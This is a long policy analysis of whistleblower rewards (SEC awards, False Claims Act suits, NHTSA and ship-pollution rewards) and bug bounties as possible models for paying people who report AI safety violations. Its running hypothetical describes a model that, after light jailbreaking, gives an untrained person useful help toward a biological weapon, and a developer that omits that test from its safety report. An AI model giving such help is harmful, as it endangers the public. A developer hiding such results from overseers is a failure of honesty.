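# Whistleblower rewards and bug bounties as models for paying people to report AI safety violations

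## What a reward adds to legal protection for people who report

A whistleblower reward is money that a government pays to someone whose report led to a penalty or a recovery. Most such schemes are American. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, pays people who report fraud on investors. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. A newer and smaller program pays for reports of vehicle safety defects. Bug bounties are comparable but involve no government. A software company makes a standing promise to pay people who report flaws in its products, under rules it writes itself.

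All of these schemes pay people for information they might otherwise keep to themselves. Companies that build advanced AI systems look like a natural place to try this, because much of the important information about their models' safety stays inside the company.

### Who knows about an AI safety failure

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety work comes from the developer itself. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on public disclosure. The average score was 47 percent for the risks of their models, 31 percent for the steps they take against those risks, and 15 percent for the effects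 of the models once in use. Those scores are two years old, and developers may do better now. The index also relied on reports that the developers submitted, so even a high score would show only that a company had published a good deal, and the company could still have left out the most important result.

Employees know the most about a developer's safety tests. Those who run a test see the result first, and they can often see who read it, whether it delayed a launch, and whether it appeared in the published report. Contractors see some of this, as do the evaluators whom a developer hires to probe a model before release. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time and access such evaluators had, who paid them, and what they are free to disclose.

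An outside tester has only the access that anyone can get or buy, so she can show what a model does but not what the company knew. Developers' terms of service also often forbid safety research, and a researcher who demonstrates a flaw may lose her account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, meaning a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

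Whistleblowers in other industries have mostly been insiders too. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90 percent worked for the organisation they reported. Roughly four in five of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The two clear outsiders were Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, the law clerk who investigated polluted groundwater in California. The sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded, so the exact share is unreliable, but the bias would have to be very large for most whistleblowers to be outsiders.

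Regulators, like customers, mostly can't see what happens inside AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 asks American developers to submit their models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", but the review is formally voluntary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Broader federal duties exist only in bills. The FRONTIER Act, which reached the House in July, would make frontier developers publish risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). S. 5601, a Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers, would require notice within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national security risk (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon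 AI supplier security*, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois already have their own frontier safety laws, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to tell authorities how they mitigate risks. Regulators learn more when disclosure is mandatory, but they still don't know everything the company knows, because the company writes the disclosure. If it is incomplete, officials need someone with inside knowledge to tell them what is missing.

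### The withheld-test case

Suppose a frontier developer starts selling a new model and publishes a safety report that describes the company's tests for dangerous capabilities but omits one. In that test, after a little jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get past its refusals), the model gave a person with no special training useful help towards making a biological weapon. An employee on the testing team has the result. The company has investors, and one of the model's customers is a federal agency. Nobody outside the company knows about the test, and so far nobody has come to harm.

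This is the withheld-test case, which resembles an example in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* in which a company deploys a model even though its own testing shows that the model could help someone build bioweapons. The federal customer is also realistic, since the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA.

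The example intentionally omits what the agency's contract promised about testing, what the company told its investors, and whether somebody dropped the test on purpose or forgot it. A lawyer would ask about all three before saying whether the employee could be paid.

### Protection, compensation, rewards and bounties

People often use "whistleblower program" for several different things. Beri and Baker define it as an office that handles tips and gives whistleblowers incentives, "such as financial payments or protection", so a program under their definition need not pay anyone. Each kind of program would treat the employee in the withheld-test case differently.

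Anti-retaliation protection limits what employers may do to workers who report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would forbid employers to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against a worker for making a covered report. Existing American protection has gaps. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no general federal statute covers private-sector workers, and California's general statute covers people who report a breach of a law or regulation, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a newer California law, SB 53, as protecting some warnings about AI risks, but only where the risk is catastrophic.

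Legal protection compensates a worker when her employer retaliates. Typically she sues or files a complaint with an agency, and if she wins, she gets money or her old job back. The amount depends on her loss. The AI bill would double the back pay, which the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* likens to punitive damages, but even the doubled amount is based on the wages she lost. An employee whose company does not retaliate receives nothing, however important her report was, which makes sense if the aim is to repair an injury.

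A reward is based on what the wrongdoer pays, so the employee could collect one without suffering retaliation, and could in principle keep her job throughout. She could also be entirely right about the withheld test and get nothing, because no authority imposed a penalty. Rewards and protection often come from the same statute, which is probably one reason people confuse them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, created the SEC's awards and also barred retaliation against the people who seek them.

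A bounty pays for finding a flaw, whether or not anyone broke a law. In the withheld-test case, an outsider who bought access to the model might get the same dangerous help from it and claim a bounty, if the developer's rules covered that kind of flaw. But she would be telling the company something it already knew, and the company might even refuse to pay her, since many bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw. Either way, the test would remain withheld. Bounty hunters aren't looking for concealment, which is what a regulator most needs to hear about.

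### The three templates

Two of the schemes that could serve as models for AI run through the government and one through the company. A sanction is the money that an authority orders a wrongdoer to pay. Original information means facts or analysis that come from the reporter's own knowledge or work and are new to the authority. A covered action is an SEC enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million, the minimum for an award. A qui tam suit is a lawsuit that a private person, the relator, brings on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The percentages below are from Beri and Baker.

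| | SEC award | Qui tam suit | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may claim | Individuals, inside or outside the company, who volunteer original information | A relator who files the suit | Usually outsiders who follow the company's rules |
| What the claimant must show | That the information led to a successful covered action | That the defendant knowingly made false claims on federal money | A flaw within the program's scope that the company can confirm |
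| Who pays | A federal fund that draws on sanctions | The government, out of what the defendant pays | The company |
| How the amount is set | 10–30% of the sanctions collected | Usually 15–25% of the recovery | The company's own scale, mostly by severity |

Both government schemes require a violation of a law that carries a money penalty. Neither was written with AI safety in mind, so the employee in the withheld-test case would have to argue that the omission misled investors or helped the company obtain federal money on false terms. The model's danger would only be background to that argument. A bounty doesn't require a broken law, so a company could offer one now for reports of dangerous capabilities. But the company that left out the test would then be paying for the reports and deciding which ones qualify.

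### Why pay for a report at all

If an employee reports a violation and the government keeps a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, millions of strangers are a little safer. She gets only a tiny share of that benefit but nearly all the trouble that follows: a hostile manager, legal bills, lost equity, and future employers who look her up. People in her position will therefore report less often than everyone else would like. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality, and their usual remedy is to pay people for the act that produces it, which in this case is reporting.

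Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, between 43 and 57 percent suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. The ranges reflect incomplete records. Famous cases may well be worse than ordinary ones, but they are the ones a prospective whistleblower has probably heard of.

Legal protection reduces what a worker loses by reporting only as far as she can prove her case, and often she can't. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up have to take that uncertainty into account.

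A reward can give an employee a financial reason to report, which ordinary legal protection can't, but only if penalties are large enough and likely enough. In an invented example, the employee in the withheld-test case would lose $900,000 in pay and prospects if the company punished her, and she puts the chance of that at 60 percent. Reporting then costs her $540,000 on average. If an anti-retaliation law would restore the whole loss, but she expects to win only half the time, the average cost drops to $270,000. Even a perfect law would only reduce it to zero. A reward of 20 percent of a $10 million sanction, with a one-in-five chance that her report leads to it, is worth $400,000 on average. Combined with the imperfect law, it leaves her $130,000 ahead. If the chance is one in ten, she is $70,000 behind.

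Whistleblowers don't seem to do it for the money, which is an obvious objection to rewards. At least 87 percent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample of 30 cases appeared to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27 percent of cases. They also cite an earlier study of people who had filed qui tam suits against drug companies. Those people could expect a large payment, but their top motives were integrity, justice and altruism. This is decent evidence that conscience moves the people who come forward. It is much weaker evidence about colleagues who saw the same thing and said nothing, since neither group includes them, and a reward is mainly aimed at those who would speak if they had less to lose. Rewards were also rarely available in the 30 cases, which makes 27 percent look fairly high.

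### What Congress has proposed for AI staff

Current federal proposals would protect AI staff who report misconduct but not reward them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in early November 2026 and does not itself pay people for reporting misconduct, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same month, also includes whistleblower protections, as Sayidali and colleagues note.

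The lack of an award seems to follow from the lack of industry-wide rules for AI. Congress typically grants awards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and the National Whistleblower Center gives the same explanation. An award paid as a percentage of a sanction is possible only if someone has breached a duty and been sanctioned for it. The House draft would have created both duties and sanctions, with penalties that Lau and colleagues put at up to $1 million a day. For now, an AI employee who hopes for a government reward has to show that what she knows is covered by a scheme Congress created for something else, such as securities fraud or false claims on public money.

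## How the SEC program and its copies turn a tip into a payment

Other agencies have copied the basic design of the SEC's reward program. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the derivatives markets, uses much the same steps and form names, according to its *Preliminary Determinations*. The federal vehicle-safety regulator and the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office also use the SEC's award range of 10 to 30 percent. In each program, the whistleblower waits while the agency investigates, wins a penalty and collects it, which can take years.

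### From the tip to an enforcement action

The SEC pays only individuals. A firm that a developer hires to evaluate an AI model could not claim an award, though one of its employees might. She would file through the SEC's website, by post or by fax, and declare under penalty of perjury that her information is true as far as she knows. Under the SEC's program rules (2021), she can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for her. The lawyer checks her identity and keeps her signed form, and she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. If she has already informally told the SEC something, she normally has 30 days to file properly or lose her claim to an award.

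Her tip also has to be voluntary. Under the current definition in *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, she must come forward before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state securities regulator asks her about the subject. If investigators ask first, she can't collect an award, even if no subpoena forced her to answer. A tip also doesn't count as voluntary if she already had a legal duty to report the information to the SEC. If an AI program copied this definition, a law that made evaluators personally responsible for reporting dangers to a regulator would also disqualify them from the program's rewards.

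The information must be original, but it doesn't have to be secret. An outsider who works out from public filings that a company's accounts can't be right may qualify, as long as her analysis reveals something the public doesn't generally know. Repeating a newspaper story doesn't count. If the SEC already knows about part of the violation, it can still pay her for information that materially adds to what it knows. It generally won't pay for information from privileged conversations between lawyers and clients, or for information that a court finds she obtained by committing a crime.

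Next, the tip must have "led to" a successful action. In the simplest case, the tip is specific and credible enough that SEC staff open an investigation and then win a case based at least partly on the conduct she reported. If an authority was already investigating that conduct, she must have contributed significantly to the result.

A whistleblower can also report inside the company first. She gets credit for what the company then passes to the SEC, including anything its own investigation finds, if she sends the SEC the same information she gave the company within 120 days of reporting internally. The SEC treats her tip as having arrived on the day of her internal report, so a colleague who goes straight to the SEC the next week still counts as reporting after her. But Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation protection covers her only if she has written to the SEC before her employer retaliates.

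Finally, the sanctions have to pass the $1 million threshold. Penalties, interest and disgorgement (the repayment of profits from a violation) all count towards the total. The SEC can add together sanctions from several proceedings about the same facts. Once the total passes the threshold, the whistleblower may also get a share of what other authorities collect using her information, for example when the Justice Department brings a criminal case.

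### The claim and the percentage

After a successful action, the SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website. Whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply, and the SEC rejects late claims, so a whistleblower or her lawyer has to watch for the notice.

Once all appeals in the case are over, enforcement staff review the claims and send each claimant a preliminary determination, which gives the proposed award or the reason for denying one. The claimant has 30 days to request the documents behind it and 60 days to object. If she requests the documents, the 60 days start when she receives them. The staff then propose a final decision, which takes effect unless a commissioner asks within 30 days for the full Commission to review it. The claimant can appeal a denial to a federal court, but she can't appeal the amount of an award if it is between 10 and 30 percent.

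Within that range, the SEC may consider only the factors in the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*. An award goes up if the information was important to the case, if the whistleblower helped the staff understand it, if she used the company's own compliance system, or if the SEC has a strong interest in enforcing the law in that area. In judging that interest, the SEC may consider the danger that the violation posed to "investors or others", so physical danger to the public could raise the award in a fraud case.

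The SEC reduces an award if the whistleblower took part in the violation, waited unreasonably long to report it, or interfered with the company's compliance system. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency reduced eight awards that year for delay, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and none for interference. The SEC is not allowed to reduce an award merely because the sum looks too large.

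Smaller cases are simpler. If a 30 percent award would be $5 million or less, meaning the SEC expects to collect no more than about $16.7 million in total, the whistleblower presumptively gets the full 30 percent. She can lose that presumption if she gave only limited help, delayed without good reason or behaved badly. If several people qualify, they share one award.

The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which gets its money from sanctions paid by violators and interest on its balance. Whistleblowers therefore don't compete with the SEC's other programs for an annual budget. The awards also don't come directly out of compensation for the investors the company cheated.

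### An award from start to finish

In an invented example, an accountant at a listed software company notices that it is recording sales from contracts that customers never signed. She tells the SEC in March 2027, before anyone has asked her about it, and the staff open an investigation. In 2029 a court orders the company to pay $12 million and its former chief executive to pay $8 million. The $20 million total is well over the threshold. The SEC posts its notice, and she applies within 90 days.

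The company pays its $12 million, but the chief executive has spent his money and pays nothing. The SEC bases her award on the $12 million it has collected, so she will get between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. Her lawyer would argue for the presumption, since 30 percent of $12 million is less than $5 million and the chief executive seems unlikely to pay much. If the SEC agrees, she receives $3.6 million, perhaps in 2031. If the chief executive later finds $1 million, she gets another $300,000. If the company had also been unable to pay, she would have received nothing.

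On the last day of fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had identified witnesses and documents, helped the staff draft subpoenas and saved them a good deal of time. The SEC paid nothing because it hadn't yet collected any money in the case.

### What the SEC has paid since 2023

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in 31 covered actions and denied awards to 275 people. It received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Very few tips earn anything, although 48 out of 27,000 isn't the success rate, because most awards concern tips from earlier years. Among the people whose claims the SEC decided that year, about one in seven got an award.

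The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives a much higher total for the year before, more than $255 million for 47 people. The table also includes the number of people for 2023, from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and for 2026, from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The figures for tips and sanctions come from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, whose adjusted figure for 2026 leaves out $235 million that the SEC treated as already satisfied in parallel cases.

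| Fiscal year | Tips | People given awards | Amount awarded | Sanctions ordered, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | about $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | about $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | about $60 million | about $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | about $158 million | about $0.9 billion |

Annual totals vary widely because a few people receive most of the money. The largest award on the SEC's list, $279 million in May 2023, accounts for almost half of that year's total. In August 2026 Wang counted $88 million in awards to 27 people for the year so far. Three people had received nearly 90 percent of it, and 14 others had each received less than $500,000. The typical award was therefore small, but the average was higher than in 2025, although her headline describes it as a historic low.

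*SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (Whistleblower Network News) reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided that quarter. By November a law firm was calling the program "alive and well" in *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (Legal 500, 2026), while Smoak, writing for another law firm, still found the SEC stingy. Both firms represent whistleblowers and have an interest in attracting clients, but the figures fit either description, depending on whether 2026 is compared with 2025 or 2023.

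The amount the SEC awards in a year also differs from the amount it pays. In fiscal 2025 it paid whistleblowers $170.2 million, almost three times what it awarded. An award becomes payable only after the SEC has collected the sanction and every claimant in the case has finished appealing, so much of that money went to people whose awards dated from earlier years. The fund's accounts support this, since the amount owed on past awards fell by $104.9 million during the year. Subtracting that from the payments leaves $65.3 million, close to the year's new awards. Looking only at payments would therefore miss the 2025 drop in awards.

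Awards also lag behind enforcement by several years. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, fewer than half as many as in 2023. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm, links the slowdown in 2025 to a 17 percent cut in the agency's staff and to the new administration's priorities. The awards of 2026 probably came mostly from older and larger cases. If sanctions stay as low as they were in 2026, then regardless of how the SEC views whistleblowers, much less money will be available for awards in a few years.

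### Compliance staff, safety staff and hired evaluators

Some of the people who know most about a violation can't claim an award for reporting it, or have to wait. The exclusion covers employees whose main job is compliance or internal audit, outside firms that do this work, people hired to investigate possible violations of law, and outside auditors who learn of a violation during certain required work. Officers and directors normally can't claim an award using what they learn from someone else's allegation or from the company's own compliance process. Companies already pay these people to find problems, and a large reward might tempt a compliance officer to let a violation grow and then take it to the SEC instead of getting the company to stop.

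An excluded person can still become eligible for an award 120 days after she tells her supervisor, the chief legal or compliance officer, or the audit committee. If she had reason to think that one of them already knew, the 120 days run from when she received the information. A compliance officer may report to the SEC on the first day, but she risks her award if she does. For most employees, 120 days is instead the deadline for taking an internal report to the SEC.

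She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the company is about to obstruct an investigation, or that telling the SEC is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The rule has no such exception for danger to people's lives. A compliance officer who knew that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to argue that the harm to investors was urgent, or wait four months while the model stayed on sale.

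The SEC wrote these categories with financial companies and accountants in mind, and it isn't clear where AI safety staff fit. The employee in the withheld-test case measures what a model can do, which is closer to engineering than to compliance, so she would probably be eligible at once. A colleague who checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires, does work much closer to compliance. As AI law grows, the exclusion could cover more safety staff, including the people best placed to notice that a safety report is false.

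The same goes for outside evaluators. A firm that probes a model for dangerous capabilities isn't usually looking for breaches of law, so its employees are probably eligible, but they probably aren't if the developer hires the firm to audit the developer's compliance with the law. The independent verification in the FRONTIER Act would create more of these compliance auditors. The SEC also cannot pay employees of foreign governments, and that rule would exclude staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

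The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the laws against money laundering, published proposed rules for its own reward program in April 2026. The underlying statute treats an employee as a whistleblower even if she reports to her employer as part of her job. Banks rely on compliance staff to spot suspicious transactions, so a program that excluded them would lose many of its best witnesses. AI developers rely similarly on safety teams, which makes FinCEN's statute a better model for AI than the SEC's exclusion. A waiting period could still make sense for the few people who have the power to fix a problem themselves.

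### Contracts that keep people away from the SEC

An employee who is eligible for an award may still think her contract forbids her to talk. The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

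The SEC first enforced this rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. The company had required employees interviewed in internal investigations to get permission from its lawyers before discussing the subject with anyone else. According to Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022), the SEC objected that employees could read the agreement as stopping them from reporting, and KBR changed the wording. The SEC did not allege that KBR had actually stopped anyone. KBR also paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower.

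Holland & Knight considers this approach aggressive. In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop calls the rule "outrageously broad" because on its face it applies to anyone who takes any action that impedes a whistleblower. He has a point about the wording, but the SEC can't easily wait for proof that a contract has silenced someone, since an employee who obeys the contract never contacts the SEC.

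In the best-known AI case, *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that whistleblowers had written to the SEC's chair about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to obtain all the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The complaint does not prove a violation, but a clause that waives awards would defeat their purpose, because employees would give up the money before they had anything to report.

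OpenAI's private ownership doesn't exempt it from the rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. The rule's subject matter limits it more, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It doesn't protect an employee who wants to warn a state AI regulator about a dangerous model if no investor has been misled. An AI reward program would need its own rule against agreements like Monolith's.

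### Dangerous cars

Vehicle defects resemble AI safety failures more closely than accounting fraud does, because they threaten lives more than investors' money. In December 2015, Congress created a program to reward people who report them, run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can pay only employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers, so an outsider who finds a fault can't claim a reward. The information must concern a defect, or a breach of a safety standard or reporting duty, that is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

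NHTSA's claims process comes from the SEC's, including the 90 days to apply after a notice. One important difference is that NHTSA's $1 million threshold counts only sanctions the government has collected, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 513.9*, a copy of the federal regulation. If a manufacturer agreed to a $5 million penalty but paid only $900,000, an NHTSA whistleblower would get nothing, while an SEC whistleblower in the same position could get up to $270,000. The vehicle law also normally requires a whistleblower to report internally first if her company has a reporting system that protects employees from retaliation. She can skip this step if she reasonably expects retaliation anyway, or if the company already knows about the problem.

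NHTSA announced its first award, of more than $24 million, in November 2021. It went to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles with faulty engines. The two companies had agreed to penalties of $210 million, but they paid only $81 million of this to the government up front. The rest was mandatory safety spending and amounts that NHTSA deferred. Kim received the maximum of 30 percent, calculated on the $81 million rather than the full $210 million, which would have given him $63 million.

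That award came six years after the law, and it seems to have been the only one by December 2024, when NHTSA finished writing the program's rules. Even if the sum was large, one award in nine years is a poor record for a program meant to encourage people to come forward.

A whistleblower reporting a defect needs engineering evidence, such as failure rates or test results, rather than proof that the company lied to make money. The agency then has to judge whether the risk is unreasonable. But the payment still depends on a legal violation. American manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and then recall it. Hyundai and Kia owed penalties because NHTSA found that they had recalled vehicles late and given it inaccurate information, not merely because their engines failed.

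Because the award is a share of the penalty, a whistleblower can earn more if her company ignores her report. If an engineer's report persuades her company to recall a dangerous car immediately, the public gets the best possible result, but she probably gets nothing because there is no penalty to share. If the company ignores her for two years, she may receive a large award. The SEC's award criteria partly address this by letting it raise the percentage when a company's voluntary disclosure has reduced the sanction, but that doesn't help if there is no sanction.

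### Polluting ships

The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships has a simpler reward. When a court convicts and fines a shipping company, the judge may give up to half of the fine to the people whose information led to the conviction. The act has no $1 million threshold and no guaranteed minimum, so a crew member can't be sure of getting anything.

In a typical case, a ship's engineers pump untreated oily waste into the sea through a bypass, which sailors call a "magic pipe", and leave the discharge out of the ship's oil record book. Inspectors are unlikely to see this happen in mid-ocean, but a junior engineer can photograph the pipe and show the pictures to the authorities at the next port.

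In the largest such case, Princess Cruise Lines agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million. A newly hired British engineer had found a magic pipe on one of its ships, told the British authorities and left his job. The court later awarded him $1 million, which was 2.5% of the total penalty but probably many years' pay for him.

The United States often can't prosecute a foreign ship for the pollution itself, which may have happened far outside American waters, so it prosecutes the ship for arriving in an American port with a false record. The withheld-test case has the same structure. The law may not forbid the dangerous capability, and outsiders may never see it, but a witness can prove that a testing record is false. Of all the schemes in this group, the ship law comes closest to paying for honest safety records. This works only because the law requires ships to keep the record book and makes falsifying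 it a crime.

### What the SEC would pay in the withheld-test case

The SEC could pay the employee only if the omission violated securities law. Most frontier developers are private companies, but the law against securities fraud also covers private sales of shares. If the developer gave its safety report to investors while raising money, or told them it had disclosed all its important test results, the SEC would still have to show that the omission made those statements misleading and that a reasonable investor would have cared. It would argue that a model with this capability could cause the company to lose its federal contract or expose it to lawsuits. The company would reply that one test among hundreds, which used jailbreaking, was not important to its value. If the company had dropped the result by mistake, the SEC's case would be even weaker.

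In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower whose tip had started an investigation into misleading disclosures to investors. But Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that public companies and their subsidiaries were the targets of less than 7 percent of the SEC's stand-alone actions that year, the lowest share since at least 2013. The SEC still lists disclosure violations among its priorities, but it might not take on a novel case about AI testing.

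If the SEC acted on a whistleblower's tip and collected $15 million, she would presumptively receive 30 percent, or $4.5 million. If it collected $100 million, she would receive between $10 million and $30 million, and the danger to the public could count in her favour. If it ordered sanctions of only $900,000, she would receive nothing.

The presumption also improves her result in the earlier calculation, where a 20 percent award and a one-in-ten chance of success left her $70,000 behind. With a 30 percent award she would be $30,000 ahead, before accounting for the years she would have to wait. But if the company had told its investors the truth and misled only the public, the SEC would have no violation to punish, and she would get no award however dangerous the model was.

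## How a False Claims Act suit lets a private person enforce the law

An SEC whistleblower has little control over what happens to her tip, and she gets nothing if the agency doesn't act on it. The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower file the lawsuit herself, and usually lets her continue if the government declines to take over the case. The Act covers only fraud on the federal government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to make one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The person who sues, called the relator, gets a share of the money recovered.

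### From the sealed complaint to the relator's share

The relator's lawyer files a complaint in federal court under seal, so neither the defendant nor the public learns of it, and gives the government a copy along with the relator's evidence. The seal lasts 60 days unless the court extends it for good cause, as Judge Don Willett explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026). In practice, extensions can run for years. While the complaint is sealed, the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the suit.

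If the Justice Department joins the suit, it takes primary responsibility for the case, and the relator (the private person who filed it) normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If the department declines, she can run the case herself, and her share rises to 25 to 30 percent because she bears more of the work and risk. The department can also ask the court to dismiss the suit over her objection, as long as she gets a chance to be heard. If the court dismisses it, she receives nothing. If the government instead penalizes the company in another proceeding, she is entitled to the same share her own suit would have earned, according to the department's *FCA Primer* (2011).

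Some people whom the SEC would turn away can sue under this Act. The Act doesn't exclude compliance staff, and it lets companies be relators, so a firm that evaluates AI models could sue in its own name. It also has no $1 million minimum. But a relator needs a lawyer, and her name normally becomes public when the court lifts the seal, whereas an SEC whistleblower can stay anonymous throughout.

A defendant found liable owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, that penalty ranged from about $14,300 to $28,600. A claim is usually a bill, so a contractor that sends one invoice a month risks little in penalties, but a pharmacy that bills for each prescription can owe more in penalties than in damages.

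In 2015 a pharmacist at Omnicare, which supplies drugs to long-term care homes, sued the company under the False Claims Act, alleging that it dispensed drugs without valid prescriptions and billed federal health programs for them. The government joined the suit. In April 2025 a jury put the loss at $135.6 million, according to Qui Notes' *The Long Litigation Nears An End* (2026). Tripling that gives $406.8 million, and the judge added $542 million in penalties, for a total of about $948.8 million.

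Relators, like SEC whistleblowers, get a share only of what the government collects. Omnicare filed for bankruptcy, and by August 2026 it and its parent company, CVS, had agreed to a proposed settlement of at least $440 million. With a share of 15 to 25 percent, the pharmacist would receive between $66 million and $110 million of a $440 million settlement, after waiting more than ten years. The same share of the full judgment would have been between $142 million and $237 million.

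### Second filers and public allegations

The SEC can split an award among several people, but the first relator to file a qui tam suit generally bars later suits by others over the same conduct. Suppose two members of a testing team know about a withheld test. One spends a month trying to get management to publish it while the other goes to a lawyer. The one who went to management may lose her whole claim. Under the SEC's rules, she would have kept her place in line for 120 days after reporting internally.

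Courts also normally dismiss a suit if its main allegations are already public, for example through a news report or a congressional hearing, so that people can't sue over what they read in the newspaper. There is an exception for an "original source", broadly someone who told the government before the news came out or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to it. AI employees who have gone public have often done so through journalists and open letters, and doing this before suing gives the defendant an extra argument for dismissal.

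The Justice Department's primer lists two more bars on qui tam suits. Nobody can sue over conduct for which the government is already seeking money in its own case, and a relator convicted for her part in the fraud can't continue her suit.

### How changes in the reward changed the number of suits

Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and offered private plaintiffs, called relators, half of whatever they recovered. By the 1940s some people were copying criminal indictments into civil complaints and claiming their half. Congress responded in 1943 by cutting the share to at most 10 percent in cases the government joined and 25 percent in the others, and by barring suits that used information the government already had. Very few people sued after that. In 1986 Congress raised the shares to roughly their present level, replaced double damages with triple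 damages and loosened the bar. Relators filed about 30 suits in fiscal 1987 and 980 in fiscal 2024. The larger reward probably explains much of this growth, but Congress changed several things at once, and federal health care spending also grew greatly.

In the year to September 2025, relators filed 1,297 suits, the most ever, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments also reached a record total of $6.888 billion (Hontos, DeLong and colleagues, 2026, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Set New Record*). More than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits, and more than $5.7 billion concerned health care, so the Act's track record mostly shows how it works against hospitals, insurers and drug companies.

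The total overstates what the government has received. It includes large judgments that are still on appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026). The largest is a verdict of about $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. If the total also includes the full Omnicare judgment, those two cases make up more than a third of it. The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) reports that relators received less money in a record year, and the pending appeals may be part of the reason.

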